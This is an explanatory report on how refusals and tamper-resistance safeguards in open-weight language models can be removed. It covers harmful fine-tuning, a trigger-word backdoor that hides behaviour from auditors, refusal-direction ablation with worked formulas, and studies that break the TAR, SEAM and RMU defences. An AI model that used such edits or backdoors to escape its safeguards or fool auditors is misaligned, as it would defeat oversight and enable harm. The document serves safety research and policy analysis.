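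Ordinary fine-tuning weakened refusals too. After the researchers trained the models on a common set of harmless instructions and answers, the rate of harmful answers rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama 2. An agency that adapts a model to its own report format could therefore accidentally weaken the model's refusals. Mixing examples of refusals into the training data reduced the damage but did not eliminate it, and a customer with the weights can leave those examples out.

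The study also suggests that a customer could hide harmful behavior from an auditor who uses only the usual test prompts. The researchers trained one version of GPT-3.5 to behave normally unless a request contained a few secret words. Without those words, 4.2% of its answers got the worst score, which is close to the original model's rate, but with them 63.3% did.

### Editing out the refusal direction

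A customer can fine-tune a model to stop refusing without knowing how it produces refusals. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso et al., 2024) examines the internals of models and describes a way to remove refusals with a short calculation and no further training.

A model represents each token it processes as a long list of numbers, called activations. Each layer uses the list to compute new values, which it adds to the existing ones. A list of 4,096 numbers can be treated as a point in a space with 4,096 dimensions, and researchers have found that a direction in that space often corresponds to a concept, such as the language of a text or its sentiment.

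Arditi and colleagues ran each model on harmful requests and on harmless ones, and averaged the activations for each group. They subtracted the harmless average from the harmful one to get a vector called the difference of means. They calculated this vector at many places in the model and kept the one that controlled refusals best. The refusal direction, r, is that vector scaled to length 1.

The arithmetic is easy to follow in a toy model with two numbers per token. Suppose the average activation is (4, 5) for harmful requests and (1, 1) for harmless ones. The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, so r = (0.6, 0.8). Now take the activation x = (3, 1). To find how far it points along r, multiply matching numbers and add them up:

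rᵀx = 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.6

The part of x along r is 2.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.56, 2.08). Subtracting this from x leaves (1.44, −1.08). The dot product with r is now 0.864 − 0.864 = 0, so the new activation has no component along r. In general, the new activation is x' = x − r rᵀx.

Someone could apply this formula to every activation while the model runs, but editing the weights once has the same effect. Some of the model's tables of weights produce the numbers that a layer adds to the activations. Each such table W becomes

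W' = W − r rᵀW

This applies the subtraction to every column of W. For example, the columns (3, 1) and (1, 2) become (1.44, −1.08) and (−0.32, 0.24). A table's output is always a weighted sum of its columns. If no column has a component along r, no weighted sum of them does either, so the edited model cannot produce a component along the refusal direction for any prompt.

The edit has the same form as the LoRA correction W + BA, with B = −r and A = rᵀW, so it amounts to a rank-1 adapter that needs no training. Finding r requires some harmful requests but no harmful answers, and the researchers estimated that applying the method to a 70-billion-weight model would cost less than $5 in computing. The technique is widely known as abliteration.

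"Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction" reports tests on 13 open-weight chat models from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families, with 1.8 to 72 billion weights. The models originally refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests. Removing the direction associated with refusal from their activations sharply reduced refusals and produced unsafe answers. Adding it made the models refuse harmless requests. One declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous.

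On another set of 159 harmful requests, the edit worked on 78 to 84% in three Qwen models. In Llama 2, the success rate depended heavily on the system prompt, a block of instructions placed before the user's request. With the default system prompt, which included safety guidelines, the edit worked on 22.6% of requests in the smallest model and 4.4% in the largest. Without it, the figures were 79.9% and 62.9%. A customer who holds the weights can leave out the system prompt, so the higher figures are the relevant ones.

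The edited models kept most of their ability. Llama 3 with 70 billion weights went from 79.9 to 79.8 on MMLU, a broad exam of knowledge, and from 91.2 to 90.8 on school mathematics. All the edited models scored lower on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, with this Llama 3 model falling from 61.8 to 59.5. Arditi and colleagues point out that TruthfulQA includes misinformation and stereotypes, which are close to the subjects that models refuse.

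Careless editing can do more damage. In Young's 2025 comparison of several ways of making the edit on models with 7 to 14 billion weights, changes in school mathematics scores ranged from a gain of 1.5 percentage points to a loss of 18.8, which was more than a quarter of that model's original score. But two of the simpler methods lowered scores by less than 0.3 points on average across three models, so a competent team could try several methods and keep the best.

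### One direction or several

Later work suggests that refusal involves more than a single direction. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger et al., 2025) reports finding cones, which are regions of directions, with up to five dimensions in every model tested. Adding any direction inside a cone strengthens refusals, and removing it weakens them. If refusal has five dimensions, a model might still refuse after one is removed.

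Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, compared 11 kinds of refusal. Some were about safety, such as refusals to help with crimes. Others were responses to requests that were incomplete or beyond the model's abilities. Each kind had its own direction, and some pairs of directions were almost at right angles. Yet adding any of the 11 had much the same effect. The model refused more requests, both harmful and harmless. The choice of direction mainly affected how the model phrased its refusal.

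Removing a direction was more selective. When the researchers removed the safety direction, safety refusals collapsed, but the model still refused roughly 30 to 50% of the requests that were incomplete or beyond its abilities. This would suit a customer trying to get around a usage restriction, who wants the model to stop refusing banned work but probably still wants to be told when a request makes no sense. Removing a direction built from a mixture of all 11 kinds of refusal suppressed refusals of every kind.

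Other researchers have separated a model's recognition of harm from its decision to refuse. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) says a model has to identify a request as harmful before it can refuse it as harmful. *HARC* (2026) also finds separate signals for harmfulness and refusal. One well-known type of jailbreak prompt suppresses the refusal signal but leaves the harmfulness signal intact. An edited model may likewise recognize that a request is harmful and answer it anyway. A monitor could in principle read the harmfulness signal and raise an alarm, but the customer decides whether to run the monitor.

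### Whether newer models resist better

Developers have had since 2024 to respond to this technique, and some people who edit models say that refusals are much harder to remove from recent ones. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) tested this claim in November 2026 on five pairs of older and newer open-weight models. Young edited each model with several methods under the same limits, then sent it 972 harmful requests and used an automatic judge to count the refusals. A customer would keep whichever edit worked best, so the table gives the lowest refusal rate from any of the main methods.

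| Pair (older, then newer) | Older: original | Older: best edit | Newer: original | Newer: best edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, Qwen3.8-27B | 76.8% | 3.9% | 89.9% | 14.0% |
| Gemma-2-27B, Gemma-4-31B | 88.3% | 26.6% | 89.3% | 0.6% |
| OLMo-2-32B, Olmo-3.1-32B | 83.2% | 3.6% | 84.1% | 10.8% |
| Mistral-Small-2409, Mistral-Small-3.2 | 55.7% | 3.7% | 73.6% | 4.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3.5-4B | 72.1% | 4.7% | 88.5% | 18.0% |

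The newer model kept noticeably more refusals in three pairs and about as many in the Mistral pair. In the Gemma pair it lost almost all of them, while the older model had kept about a quarter. Results for individual methods varied much more. One method that cut refusals to 3.6% on the older OLMo left 65% on the newer one, and another failed completely on the newer Gemma. Someone who tried only one method might well have concluded that a new model was resistant.

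These numbers are rough. Young ran each method once on most of the models, and repeat runs on the two small models suggest that a result can easily move by about nine points. Nobody has checked the judge against human labels on edited models. More importantly, the limits on each edit make the figures a poor guide to what a determined customer could do.

Young also tested eight edited copies that other people had already published online, and four of them refused less than the study's best edit of the same model. A copy of Qwen3.8-27B refused 1.4% of the requests and one of Olmo-3.1-32B refused 0.7%, with average ability within one percentage point of the originals. A state's engineers should be able to do at least as well, and they could start from such a copy if the model they wanted was open-weight.

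Some laboratories have trained models specifically to withstand this kind of edit, with mixed results so far. Most of the models in the table, by contrast, went through only their developers' normal safety training.

### Side effects

An edited model may answer every request and still be worse at the task. In an experiment Young cites, removing the refusal direction raised a model's rate of unsafe compliance from 0.10 to 0.47, but raised its score on a computer-security task only from 0.46 to 0.50.

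The edit can also change how a model makes decisions unrelated to refusals. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (Fafuła, 2026) compared the original and edited versions of a Gemma model and a Qwen model on stock-market forecasts. Each version read the same background material on 60 Warsaw companies and predicted each week whether each share would rise or fall. The study covered 18 weeks and 21,600 predictions. No version refused the task, so any difference between the original and edited versions was a side effect of the edit.

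Both edited models were more optimistic than their originals. The Gemma model predicted a rise 12.2 percentage points more often, and the Qwen model 7.4 points more often. Each forecast had to include a sentence arguing against its own prediction, and the edited models wrote longer ones, by an average of 4 words for Gemma and 7.4 for Qwen. They also used fewer words of doubt, which fell from about 3.5 to 1.3 per 100 words in the Qwen model.

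On a scale from 0 to 1, stated confidence rose by 0.109 in the edited Qwen model and fell by 0.008 in the edited Gemma model. The drop in Gemma is tiny, but it means a customer can't apply the same correction to every model it edits.

None of the versions could forecast the market, but Warsaw's main index rose 15.4% over the period, so the extra optimism wasn't obviously a mistake. The study covers one task and two model families, and one supplier made both edited copies. But if a similar shift appeared in a model that assesses intelligence reports, an analyst would see more favourable assessments with fewer warnings and couldn't detect the change from any single answer. A state customer could find and correct the shift if it thought to test for it.

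### What a refusal is worth to the vendor

A trained refusal gives little protection against a customer that holds the weights and has decided to break the restriction. Removing the refusal takes a little engineering work, and testing the result takes more. The published evidence on ablation comes mostly from models with 72 billion weights or fewer, and Arditi and colleagues caution that their finding might not carry over to the largest proprietary models. But Perplexity retrained a model with 671 billion weights without trouble, so size alone is unlikely to prevent removal, and a customer can try another method if one fails.

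Refusals matter most when a model can tell from the request that a task is prohibited and already knows how to do it, as with writing malicious code. They add little to a ban on mass surveillance, because those requests often look like ordinary summarising, or to a ban on autonomous weapons, because the model's unreliability is a bigger obstacle than its refusals.

A refusal still constrains people who can use the model but can't edit it, which in a large agency is nearly everyone. An analyst who gets a refusal has to find a jailbreak, drop the request or ask someone with access to the weights to change the model, and that person may want to know who authorised it. The restriction then depends on the agency's own procedures, much as a contract term does, but the analyst learns that there is a restriction. To provide this modest benefit, the vendor takes on the legal risk that the D.C. Circuit's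 ruling created.

A missing refusal also would not prove that anyone had set out to remove it. If an auditor with the right clearance found that an agency's copy no longer refused banned requests, the agency could answer that it had only fine-tuned the model on its own paperwork. The auditor would have to take that explanation seriously, because Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken refusals.

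## Training a model to resist tampering: TAR and its tests

Tampering Attack Resistance, or TAR, is meant to prepare a model for someone who retrains it later, which ordinary refusal training does not do. The developer repeatedly attacks a copy of the model, checks how well the attack worked, and adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would work less well. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) introduced the method in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* and claimed that it withstood thousands of steps of fine-tuning, whereas ordinary refusals can collapse after a handful. A step is one adjustment of the weights, made after the model has processed a batch of examples.

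Mazeika (2024), one of TAR's inventors, said in a talk that it was "crazy and surprising" to see the method work on large language models. Other researchers soon found it less effective than it had seemed.

### Rehearsing the attack

TAR has two stages. In the first, the developer adds an ordinary safeguard, which doesn't have to withstand tampering. Tamirisa and colleagues mostly used one that suppresses knowledge. They trained the model to produce random-looking activations for text on a forbidden subject and to keep predicting other text well.

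The second stage nests one training loop inside another. The inner loop simulates an attack by fine-tuning a copy of the model on the forbidden subject for up to 64 steps. The outer loop trains the defense. It measures how well the attacked copy handles the forbidden subject, changes the original weights so that the model would do worse on it after such an attack, and starts the next simulated attack from the new weights. In the main experiments, the outer loop ran 750 times.

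In symbols, the developer looks for the weights θ that minimise

λ_TR · E[L_TR(attack(θ); D_TR)] + λ_retain · L_retain(θ; D_retain)

Here attack(θ) is the model's weights after a simulated attack. The tamper-resistance loss, L_TR, is low when the attacked model is still bad at the forbidden subject, as measured on the texts D_TR. E is the average over simulated attacks. L_retain is low when the model, before any attack, still handles the ordinary texts D_retain well. The developer chooses the two λ values to weight these goals.

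Without the second term, the developer could defeat every attack by overwriting the model with noise. The term has two parts:

L_retain = E[L_LM(θ, x) + ‖h_θ(x) − h_θ₀(x)‖²]

L_LM is the usual next-token prediction error on an ordinary text x. The other part is the squared distance between the model's activations on that text, h_θ(x), and its activations at the end of the first stage, when its weights were θ₀. This distance grows if the model begins to process ordinary text differently.

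An obvious choice for L_TR would be to make the attacker's prediction error as large as possible. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried this, the model learned to make the error shoot up during the attacker's first few steps, after which the attacker recovered. They got better results by maximising the model's uncertainty, or entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

where pᵢ is the probability that the model gives to token i. With only four possible tokens, H is 0 when the model is certain of one of them, and reaches its maximum of about 1.39 when each has a probability of 25%. L_TR is −H, so training rewards a model that is still guessing after the attack. Fine-tuning works by following the slope of the error downhill. The aim is to leave the attacker on a high plateau, where there is hardly any slope to follow.

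Calculating exactly how a change in θ would carry through dozens of attack steps is impractical for a model with billions of weights. TAR therefore treats the attacker's change to the weights as fixed. It finds an adjustment that would make the attacked copy worse at the forbidden subject and applies it to the original. Longer rehearsals protected the model for longer but needed more computing.

### What the first tests found

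Tamirisa and colleagues applied TAR to a Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights, making separate versions for biology, chemistry and computer security. They tested the versions on the same 3,668 multiple-choice questions about hazardous subjects that Epifantsev and colleagues used. Guessing would score 25%. They then attacked each version in 24 to 26 ways, mostly for 500 steps, and averaged the results. The last two columns give scores on MMLU, the general knowledge exam, excluding questions on each version's subject.

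| Subject | Hazardous questions: undefended | TAR before attack | TAR after attack (average) | General exam: undefended | General exam: TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5% | 28.1% | 35.2% | 67.3% | 54.7% |
| Chemistry | 47.8% | 28.4% | 27.1% | 68.2% | 56.5% |
| Computer security | 46.4% | 23.6% | 28.6% | 68.2% | 60.7% |

Four other methods of suppressing knowledge left the model scoring 61 to 66% on the biology questions after the same attacks, so TAR looked like a big improvement. However, it lowered general knowledge scores by 10.6 percentage points on average. The developer can choose a milder version by lowering λ_TR. When the researchers cut it from 4 to 1, the general knowledge score in the biology experiment rose to 62.5%, but the average score on hazardous questions after the attacks also rose, to 39.9%.

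TAR was much less effective at preserving refusals. After tampering, jailbreak prompts worked 63.9% of the time on the TAR model and 72.5% on the ordinary one. TAR also lowered the model's conversation score from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10.

A customer could still fine-tune a TAR model for a harmless purpose. Training the biology version on economics texts raised its economics score from 59.7% to 64.7%, while its score on hazardous biology rose only from 28.1% to 30.1%. But Tamirisa and colleagues warn that if the training data includes text on the forbidden subject, the model may perform poorly overall. That would be a problem for a biodefence laboratory, whose everyday documents are about that subject.

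An early version of TAR failed against attacks that trained the model first on ordinary text and then on the forbidden subject. The researchers added this type of attack to the simulated attacks used in TAR's training, and the model's score after the attack fell from 58.7% to 29.7%. They took this as evidence that developers can fix weaknesses as they find them. The result also suggests that TAR protects best against attacks the developer has already thought of, and a customer who holds the weights can try others after delivery.

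### The retest

*On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, December 2024) retested TAR and an earlier defence called RepNoise. Qi had also led the 2023 study in which ten examples were enough to remove most refusals. The team included Peter Henderson, whose earlier work on small models had inspired TAR, according to Mazeika. They tested the models that each defence's inventors had released, and mostly used the kinds of attack that the inventors said the defence could resist.

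They first repeated three of the original attacks on TAR five times each, changing only the random order of the training examples. In the original tests, two of these attacks had failed completely and the third had raised the model's score on the biology questions to about 45%. In the retest, the best run of each attack passed 60%, which is close to the undefended model's score. The original results were within the range of the new ones, so nobody had misreported them. But an attacker can repeat a failed attack and keep the best result.

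RepNoise failed in the same way. Its developers had reported that a defended model still refused over 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples, but their code presented the examples in the same order in every run. Qi and colleagues shuffled the examples and found that, under two of the original settings, the worst of five runs left the defended model about as harmful as an undefended one.

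Tamirisa and colleagues looked into the TAR result and found that their software had not shuffled the data as instructed, so their tests used only orderings that had already appeared in training. After they fixed this, protection was consistent for 500 steps and variable by 1,000. They updated their results to match, although the paper's abstract still reads "thousands of steps".

Qi and colleagues also examined why some attacks on TAR failed. The first few training steps changed the weights enormously, which probably wrecked the model before it could relearn anything. An attack that started more gently avoided this and recovered most of the hazardous knowledge every time. Switching from the inventors' own training program to a standard one also made attacks more reliable. Much of TAR's protection seems to have come from disruption in the first few steps rather than from a plateau that holds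 the attacker back indefinitely, which would be a strong defence.

LoRA, the small-adapter method of fine-tuning, largely broke TAR too. Tamirisa and colleagues had reported this themselves, but it barely affected their average across attacks. The first version of their paper listed 28 attacks on the biology model. Twenty used the same method on the same data with different settings, and only two used LoRA. Suppose 26 attacks leave a model scoring 30% and the two LoRA attacks bring it back to 65%. The average is 32.5%, which looks close to guessing, even though anyone who tries LoRA gets 65%. Ten more failed attacks would lower the average further without making the model any safer.

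Qi and colleagues suggest rating defences the way testers rate safes. A TL-15 rating means that a safe withstands an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes. It doesn't cover other tools or longer attempts. A claim that a model withstands 500 steps of a particular kind of fine-tuning would be similarly useful, as long as nobody reads it as a claim about fine-tuning in general.

The retest also cast doubt on whether TAR removes knowledge. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the biology model only on text whose content TAR's training was meant to preserve, which included nothing about biological weapons. The model still recovered most of its score on the hazardous questions. It couldn't have learned the answers from that text, so it must already have had them. RepNoise models went back to answering harmful questions after training on just 100 harmless examples.

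The testers raised the first released TAR model's score from about 25% to above 45% without fine-tuning, by putting the questions in the model's usual chat format and letting it answer in free text. Tamirisa and colleagues had by then found that material on the forbidden subject had contaminated the data meant to preserve ordinary abilities, and they released a corrected model without this weakness. But the corrected model often produced gibberish in response to basic questions such as "What is microbiology?"

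The defended model also lost far more ability than its score on MMLU, a general knowledge exam, suggests. That score was 55.0%, down from 65.7% for the undefended model, but school mathematics fell from 74.4% to 4.8% and coding from 54.7% to 21.1%. The defended model also complied with more harmful requests on other subjects. On one test the rate rose from 22.2% to 32.2%, probably because the new training had disturbed the original refusals. An agency that tried this model on ordinary office work would reject it well before considering tampering.

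### Twenty-one models and nine attacks

Qi and colleagues tested two defences, while Hossain and colleagues built TAMPERBENCH, a test suite that runs the same attacks on many models. Hossain and colleagues tested 21 models with 0.6 to 8 billion weights, including five versions of Llama 3 that other researchers had defended in different ways. The nine attacks ranged from harmless fine-tuning to deliberate training on harmful answers, and one altered the model's activations while it ran. For each model and attack, a program tried 40 variants and kept the most harmful result within the 10% limit on lost MMLU-Pro score. This search adapted each attack to the model, although the list of nine kinds of attack was fixed.

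An automatic judge scored the answers from 0 to 1 for how fully the model complied and how specific and convincing each answer was. All 21 models scored above 0.74 under their worst attack. The undefended models with 7 or 8 billion weights scored between 0.86 and 0.90.

TAR lowered the worst score by 0.12 compared with the same Llama model undefended. But before any attack, the TAR model scored only about 0.18 on MMLU-Pro, against about 0.45 for the undefended one. Some of this gap came from answers that weren't in the requested format, but most came from wrong answers. The 10% limit was also relative to each model's own starting score, so an attacked TAR model only had to stay above roughly 0.16. Since the judge gave higher scores to specific and convincing answers, some of TAR's apparent safety may come from the model being less capable.

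Hossain and colleagues also trained seven defences into three models, using the settings each defence's inventors recommended. On the two chat models, four of the defences left the average harmfulness score under malicious attacks within 0.04 of the score with no defence. Two others cut the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores from between 0.38 and 0.46 to below 0.10, and the models' harmfulness scores still averaged at least 0.70. TAR lowered the average harmfulness score from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two.

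Poor settings could explain some of these failures, so the researchers tuned the settings of two defences against a much weaker attack, a short training run in which few of the examples were harmful. This helped in some cases. One defence, Booster, cut the score after the weak attack from 0.56 to 0.07 on a Qwen model, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on a Llama model. Every model defended this way still scored at least 0.82 under a full-strength attack.

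They also attacked two larger models, with 30 trials per attack. Llama 3 with 70 billion weights reached 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the 8-billion version under a similar attack, and a Qwen model with 32 billion weights reached 0.86, compared with 0.81. Neither large model had a special defence, so these results only show that size alone doesn't protect a model. TAR might work better at that scale, but Tamirisa and colleagues say the computing it needs is an obstacle to using it on larger models.

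### Models that lose their abilities when retrained for harm

A different kind of defence lets the attacker retrain the model but makes it worse at everything else in the process. *Self-Destructive Language Model* (2025) describes one version, called SEAM. It relies on gradients. A gradient is a list of numbers, one for each weight, that gives the direction in which the model's error on some task rises fastest. Fine-tuning moves the weights the opposite way. SEAM trains the model so that the gradient for harmful tasks and the gradient for ordinary tasks point in opposite directions. It does this by minimising

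L_SD = cos(g_harm, g_ord)

which is 1 when the two gradients point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles, and −1 when they are opposed.

Suppose a model has two weights, g_harm is (3, 4) and g_ord is (−3, −4). An attacker takes a small step against g_harm, changing the weights by (−0.03, −0.04). Multiplying the matching numbers and adding the products gives an estimate of the change in each error. The error on harmful tasks changes by 3 × (−0.03) + 4 × (−0.04) = −0.25, so the model gets better at them. The error on ordinary tasks rises by 0.25. If g_ord were (4, −3) instead, at right angles to g_harm, the same step would leave ordinary ability unchanged.

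SEAM adds one term that makes harmful answers less likely from the start and another that trains the model on refusals. It is meant to ensure that an attacker's fine-tuning is either too weak to work or strong enough to ruin the model.

A customer that has kept the original file loses only computing time when a model is ruined, though, because it can copy the file and try again. SEAM's inventors tested some attacks designed around their defence, but they leave for future work those that pursue one harmful task while deliberately preserving general ability, which is what a customer wanting a useful model would try. SDD, one of the seven defences that Hossain and colleagues trained, was also meant to degrade a model under malicious fine-tuning, and it was among the four that made almost no difference.

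A vendor that supplied a self-destructing model to a government would also take a legal risk. The supply-chain law in the Anthropic case covers sabotage, and a model that secretly breaks when the customer retrains it sounds much more like sabotage than one that openly refuses a request. Telling the customer in advance would reduce that risk, but it would also reveal what the customer had to get around.

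### Getting past the defences without fine-tuning

TAR and SEAM are both meant to defend a model against fine-tuning. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (May 2026), Kuo, Smith and Yadav tried two methods that involve no training. One was refusal-direction ablation, the short calculation that edits refusals out of the weights. The other was to write the first few words of the model's answer in a cooperative tone and let the model continue.

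On a Llama model with 8 billion weights, the second method had only a small effect, but ablation worked well. Across three sets of harmful requests, the model with SEAM gave harmful answers to at most 2% of requests before ablation and to between 73% and 96% afterwards. The undefended model went from between 5% and 13% to between 85% and 97%, so SEAM offered little protection. TAR did better on two of the sets, with rates of 26% and 62% after ablation. On the third, Kuo and colleagues report 33% in one table and 77% in another, so it is hard to say how well TAR resisted ablation.

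A request counted as successful if any of 96 versions of the edit produced a harmful answer, which makes ablation look stronger than it would with a single edit. But ten versions chosen in advance still achieved, on average, 85% of the success rate of all 96.

SEAM's self-destruction was never triggered because nobody had fine-tuned the model. The SEAM model scored 63.0% on MMLU before a typical edit and 61.5% after. The TAR model scored 47.4% before and 48.4% after, far below the undefended model's 68.0%. As in the earlier tests, the model that resisted best had also lost the most ability.

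*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, makes the same general objection. A customer that runs a model itself may not need to change the weights, because it can manipulate the prompts or activations instead, which takes far fewer resources. A test that measures only resistance to fine-tuning does not detect these attacks.

Kuo and colleagues propose a remedy called abliteration-resistant tuning, or ART. It works much like TAR but trains against a different attack. In each round, the training program removes a refusal direction from a copy of the model, choosing the layer where this makes harmful answers most likely. It then adjusts the original weights so that the edited copy is less likely to produce harmful answers. A second term in the training loss keeps the original model refusing.

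In a Gemma model with 1 billion weights, ART reduced the success rate of ablation from 93% to 49%, but it also raised refusals of harmless requests from zero to 11%. On the larger Llama model, ART alone cut the success rate of ablation from 99% to 65% but did nothing against fine-tuning, which still worked about 77% of the time. Adding ART to TAR lowered the success rate to 43% for fine-tuning and 67% for ablation, which means two thirds of the ablated model's answers were still harmful. These were among the best results of any combination tested.

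ART adds one more attack to those used in training, so, like TAR, it is weak against attacks outside that set. Kuo and colleagues argue that a defence will remain vulnerable as long as the model still contains the harmful knowledge and the defence only suppresses it. Another version of their paper, *Jailbreaking Open-Weight LLM Defenses Without Fine-tuning*, concludes that current defences "have not moved beyond shallow alignment". This is the main argument for trying to delete the knowledge from a finished model, or for leaving it out of the training data.

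### Whose costs go up

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares what inventors of defences report with what outside testers find. Inventors often report that a model withstood thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training examples, while the best resistance outsiders had confirmed was around several hundred training steps. Part of this gap comes from the units, because a single step can use dozens of examples. But TAR's original claim was in steps, so the difference in units doesn't explain the gap in its case. The assessment's many signatories include both Dan Hendrycks, who co-supervised the work on TAR, and Henderson, who helped retest it, so it reflects more than the critics' opinion.

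Even resistance to thousands of steps of fine-tuning might not protect a model much. Casper and colleagues point out that this many steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. If one run costs that much, the 40 trials that Hossain and colleagues gave each attack would cost a few thousand dollars at most. Larger models would cost more to fine-tune, and Casper and colleagues say it is unclear how hard it would be for an attacker to get suitable training data. Getting that data could be a real obstacle for some weapons subjects, though less so for a state that already has files on them.

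Tamirisa and colleagues, who developed TAR, write that tamper resistance "raises the initial costs for adversaries" but that people can eventually get around it, and they recommend it as a supplement to other measures. Qi and colleagues accept that such defences may make attacks harder in some cases. Casper and colleagues say that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, and that a defence can at best make this sufficiently onerous.

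The people most likely to give up are those with little skill or patience. Mazeika's examples of who might misuse a published model were "terrorist groups and death cults", and a small group without an engineer could well fail against a defence that a Princeton laboratory can break. But one skilled person can strip the safeguard from an open-weight model and publish the result for everyone else to download, as people have already done with the edited models that Young tested. The Effective Altruism Forum post *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* adds that an attacker may be able to get an AI model to do the engineering, leaving expense as the only obstacle.

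These defences may be more useful when a customer weakens a model's safeguards by accident, for example by fine-tuning it on the company's own paperwork. After harmless fine-tuning, one of the defended models that Hossain and colleagues tested had a lower harmfulness score than the undefended version, 0.26 against 0.35. The defences could also help a vendor that sells fine-tuning through an API. The vendor can inspect the data and limit the length of each run, so a safeguard that lasts for a few hundred steps might be enough.

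Neither advantage applies to a state customer that holds the weights and wants the restriction gone. It can work from as many copies as it likes and switch to ablation if fine-tuning fails. Delaying an attacker is useful when someone may intervene before the attack succeeds, but on an air-gapped network the vendor can't tell that an attack has started. The vendor would also have to sell a noticeably worse model, at least with TAR in its present form, which would give a state that only wanted a good model a reason to buy from somebody else.

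## Unlearning dangerous knowledge: RMU and its reversal

Unlearning is training meant to remove particular knowledge from a finished model. It targets the harmful knowledge that, as Kuo and colleagues pointed out, TAR and SEAM leave in place. If it worked, a customer would gain nothing by removing the model's refusals, at least for work that depends on specialist knowledge, such as biological weapons research.

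### Erased or hidden

When an unlearned model gets a question wrong, the fact may have been erased from its weights, or it may still be there in a form the model can no longer use. A customer who holds the weights can try to recover hidden knowledge, but would have to supply any erased knowledge themselves.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define the difference with a thought experiment. Take a fact that nobody could guess, such as whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. The answer is 1948. Now imagine a world in which it is 1949, and suppose that a developer in each world trains a model and then makes it unlearn the date. If the unlearning erased the date, nobody could tell from the finished weights which world a model came from. In symbols,

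I(U(θ), Y) = 0

where Y is the answer, θ is the weights after training and U(θ) is the weights after unlearning. I, the mutual information, measures how much the weights reveal about the answer. If it is above zero, some trace of the date remains, however badly the model answers.

Nobody can calculate this for a real model, so researchers rely on indirect evidence. If a model recovers its knowledge after training on text that doesn't contain the answers, or after someone deletes some of its weights, the knowledge must still have been in the model. Fast relearning from the forbidden material itself is weaker evidence, unless researchers can compare the model with one that never knew the subject. A failed attempt at recovery proves little, because another method might succeed.

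### The WMDP test

Epifantsev and colleagues and Tamirisa and colleagues both took their hazardous-knowledge questions from the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy test (WMDP), which Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) introduced in *The WMDP Benchmark*. The test has 1,273 questions on biology, 1,987 on computer security and 408 on chemistry, each with four possible answers. Academics and consultants wrote them at a cost of more than $200,000.

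Publishing questions about how to make weapons would be dangerous, so the questions cover knowledge that leads up to the hazardous material or is closely related to it. At least two experts checked each question. The experts removed 122 biology questions as too sensitive, and Li and colleagues kept these as a private test. A model scored about the same on the private and public questions, both before and after unlearning, so the public test seems to be a reasonable proxy for more dangerous knowledge.

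A model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help with a weapon. A high score is harder to interpret, because a model may know many separate facts but be unable to combine them into a workable plan.

### How RMU works

Li and colleagues published an unlearning method along with the test. Representation misdirection for unlearning, or RMU, disrupts a model's activations when it reads hazardous text and tries to leave them alone when it reads anything else. The developer chooses a layer fairly early in the model, picks a random direction u of length 1, and keeps an unaltered copy of the model for comparison. Training then minimises a loss with two parts:

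L_forget = average of ‖h_new(t) − c·u‖² over the tokens t of hazardous texts

L_retain = average of ‖h_new(t) − h_old(t)‖² over the tokens t of ordinary texts

L = L_forget + α · L_retain

Here h_new(t) is the activation on token t at the chosen layer of the model being trained, and h_old(t) is the unaltered copy's activation on the same token. The number c sets how far to push the activations, and α sets how much weight training gives to preserving everything else.

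Suppose a toy model represents each token with two numbers, and let u = (0.8, 0.6) and c = 10, so the target cu is (8, 6). A hazardous token starts with the activation (2, 1), whose squared distance from the target is 6² + 5² = 61. If training moves the activation to (7, 5), the squared distance falls to 1² + 1² = 2. The target is unrelated to the meaning of the text, so the later layers receive a large signal that they cannot use. For an ordinary token, the second part of the loss penalises any movement of the activation from its original value.

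The direction in which RMU pushes the activations hardly matters. Li and colleagues first chose it carefully, then found that the method worked because it made the activations much larger than usual. They needed to change only three layers, which is convenient for the developer but leaves the rest of the model as it was. They acknowledged that RMU "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it".

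The researchers used RMU on biology and computer security but not on chemistry, where they were unsure that the benefit would justify the loss of general ability. The table shows the scores of three open-weight models before and after RMU. Random guessing would score 25% on the first three tests, and the conversation score is out of 10.

| Test | Zephyr, 7 billion weights | Yi, 34 billion weights | Mixtral 8x7B |
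|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology | 63.7% → 31.2% | 75.3% → 30.7% | 74.8% → 34.0% |
| Hazardous computer security | 44.0% → 28.2% | 49.7% → 29.0% | 52.0% → 30.8% |
| General exam (MMLU) | 58.1% → 57.1% | 72.6% → 70.6% | 68.2% → 67.1% |
| Conversation | 7.33 → 7.10 | 7.65 → 7.59 | 8.30 → 8.17 |

Three older unlearning methods did much worse than RMU on Zephyr, which still scored 44 to 60% on hazardous biology after they were applied, while its general exam score fell to between 41 and 51%. RMU's losses were small overall but large in subjects close to the hazardous material. The model lost much of its knowledge of introductory virology and ordinary computer security, which a public health agency or a network defence team would want to keep.

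Li and colleagues suggest that a developer could offer the unlearned model to the public and the full model to approved users such as virologists and security professionals. A government body with a biodefence mission would have a good claim to approval. It would then receive the full model from the vendor and have no removed knowledge to recover.

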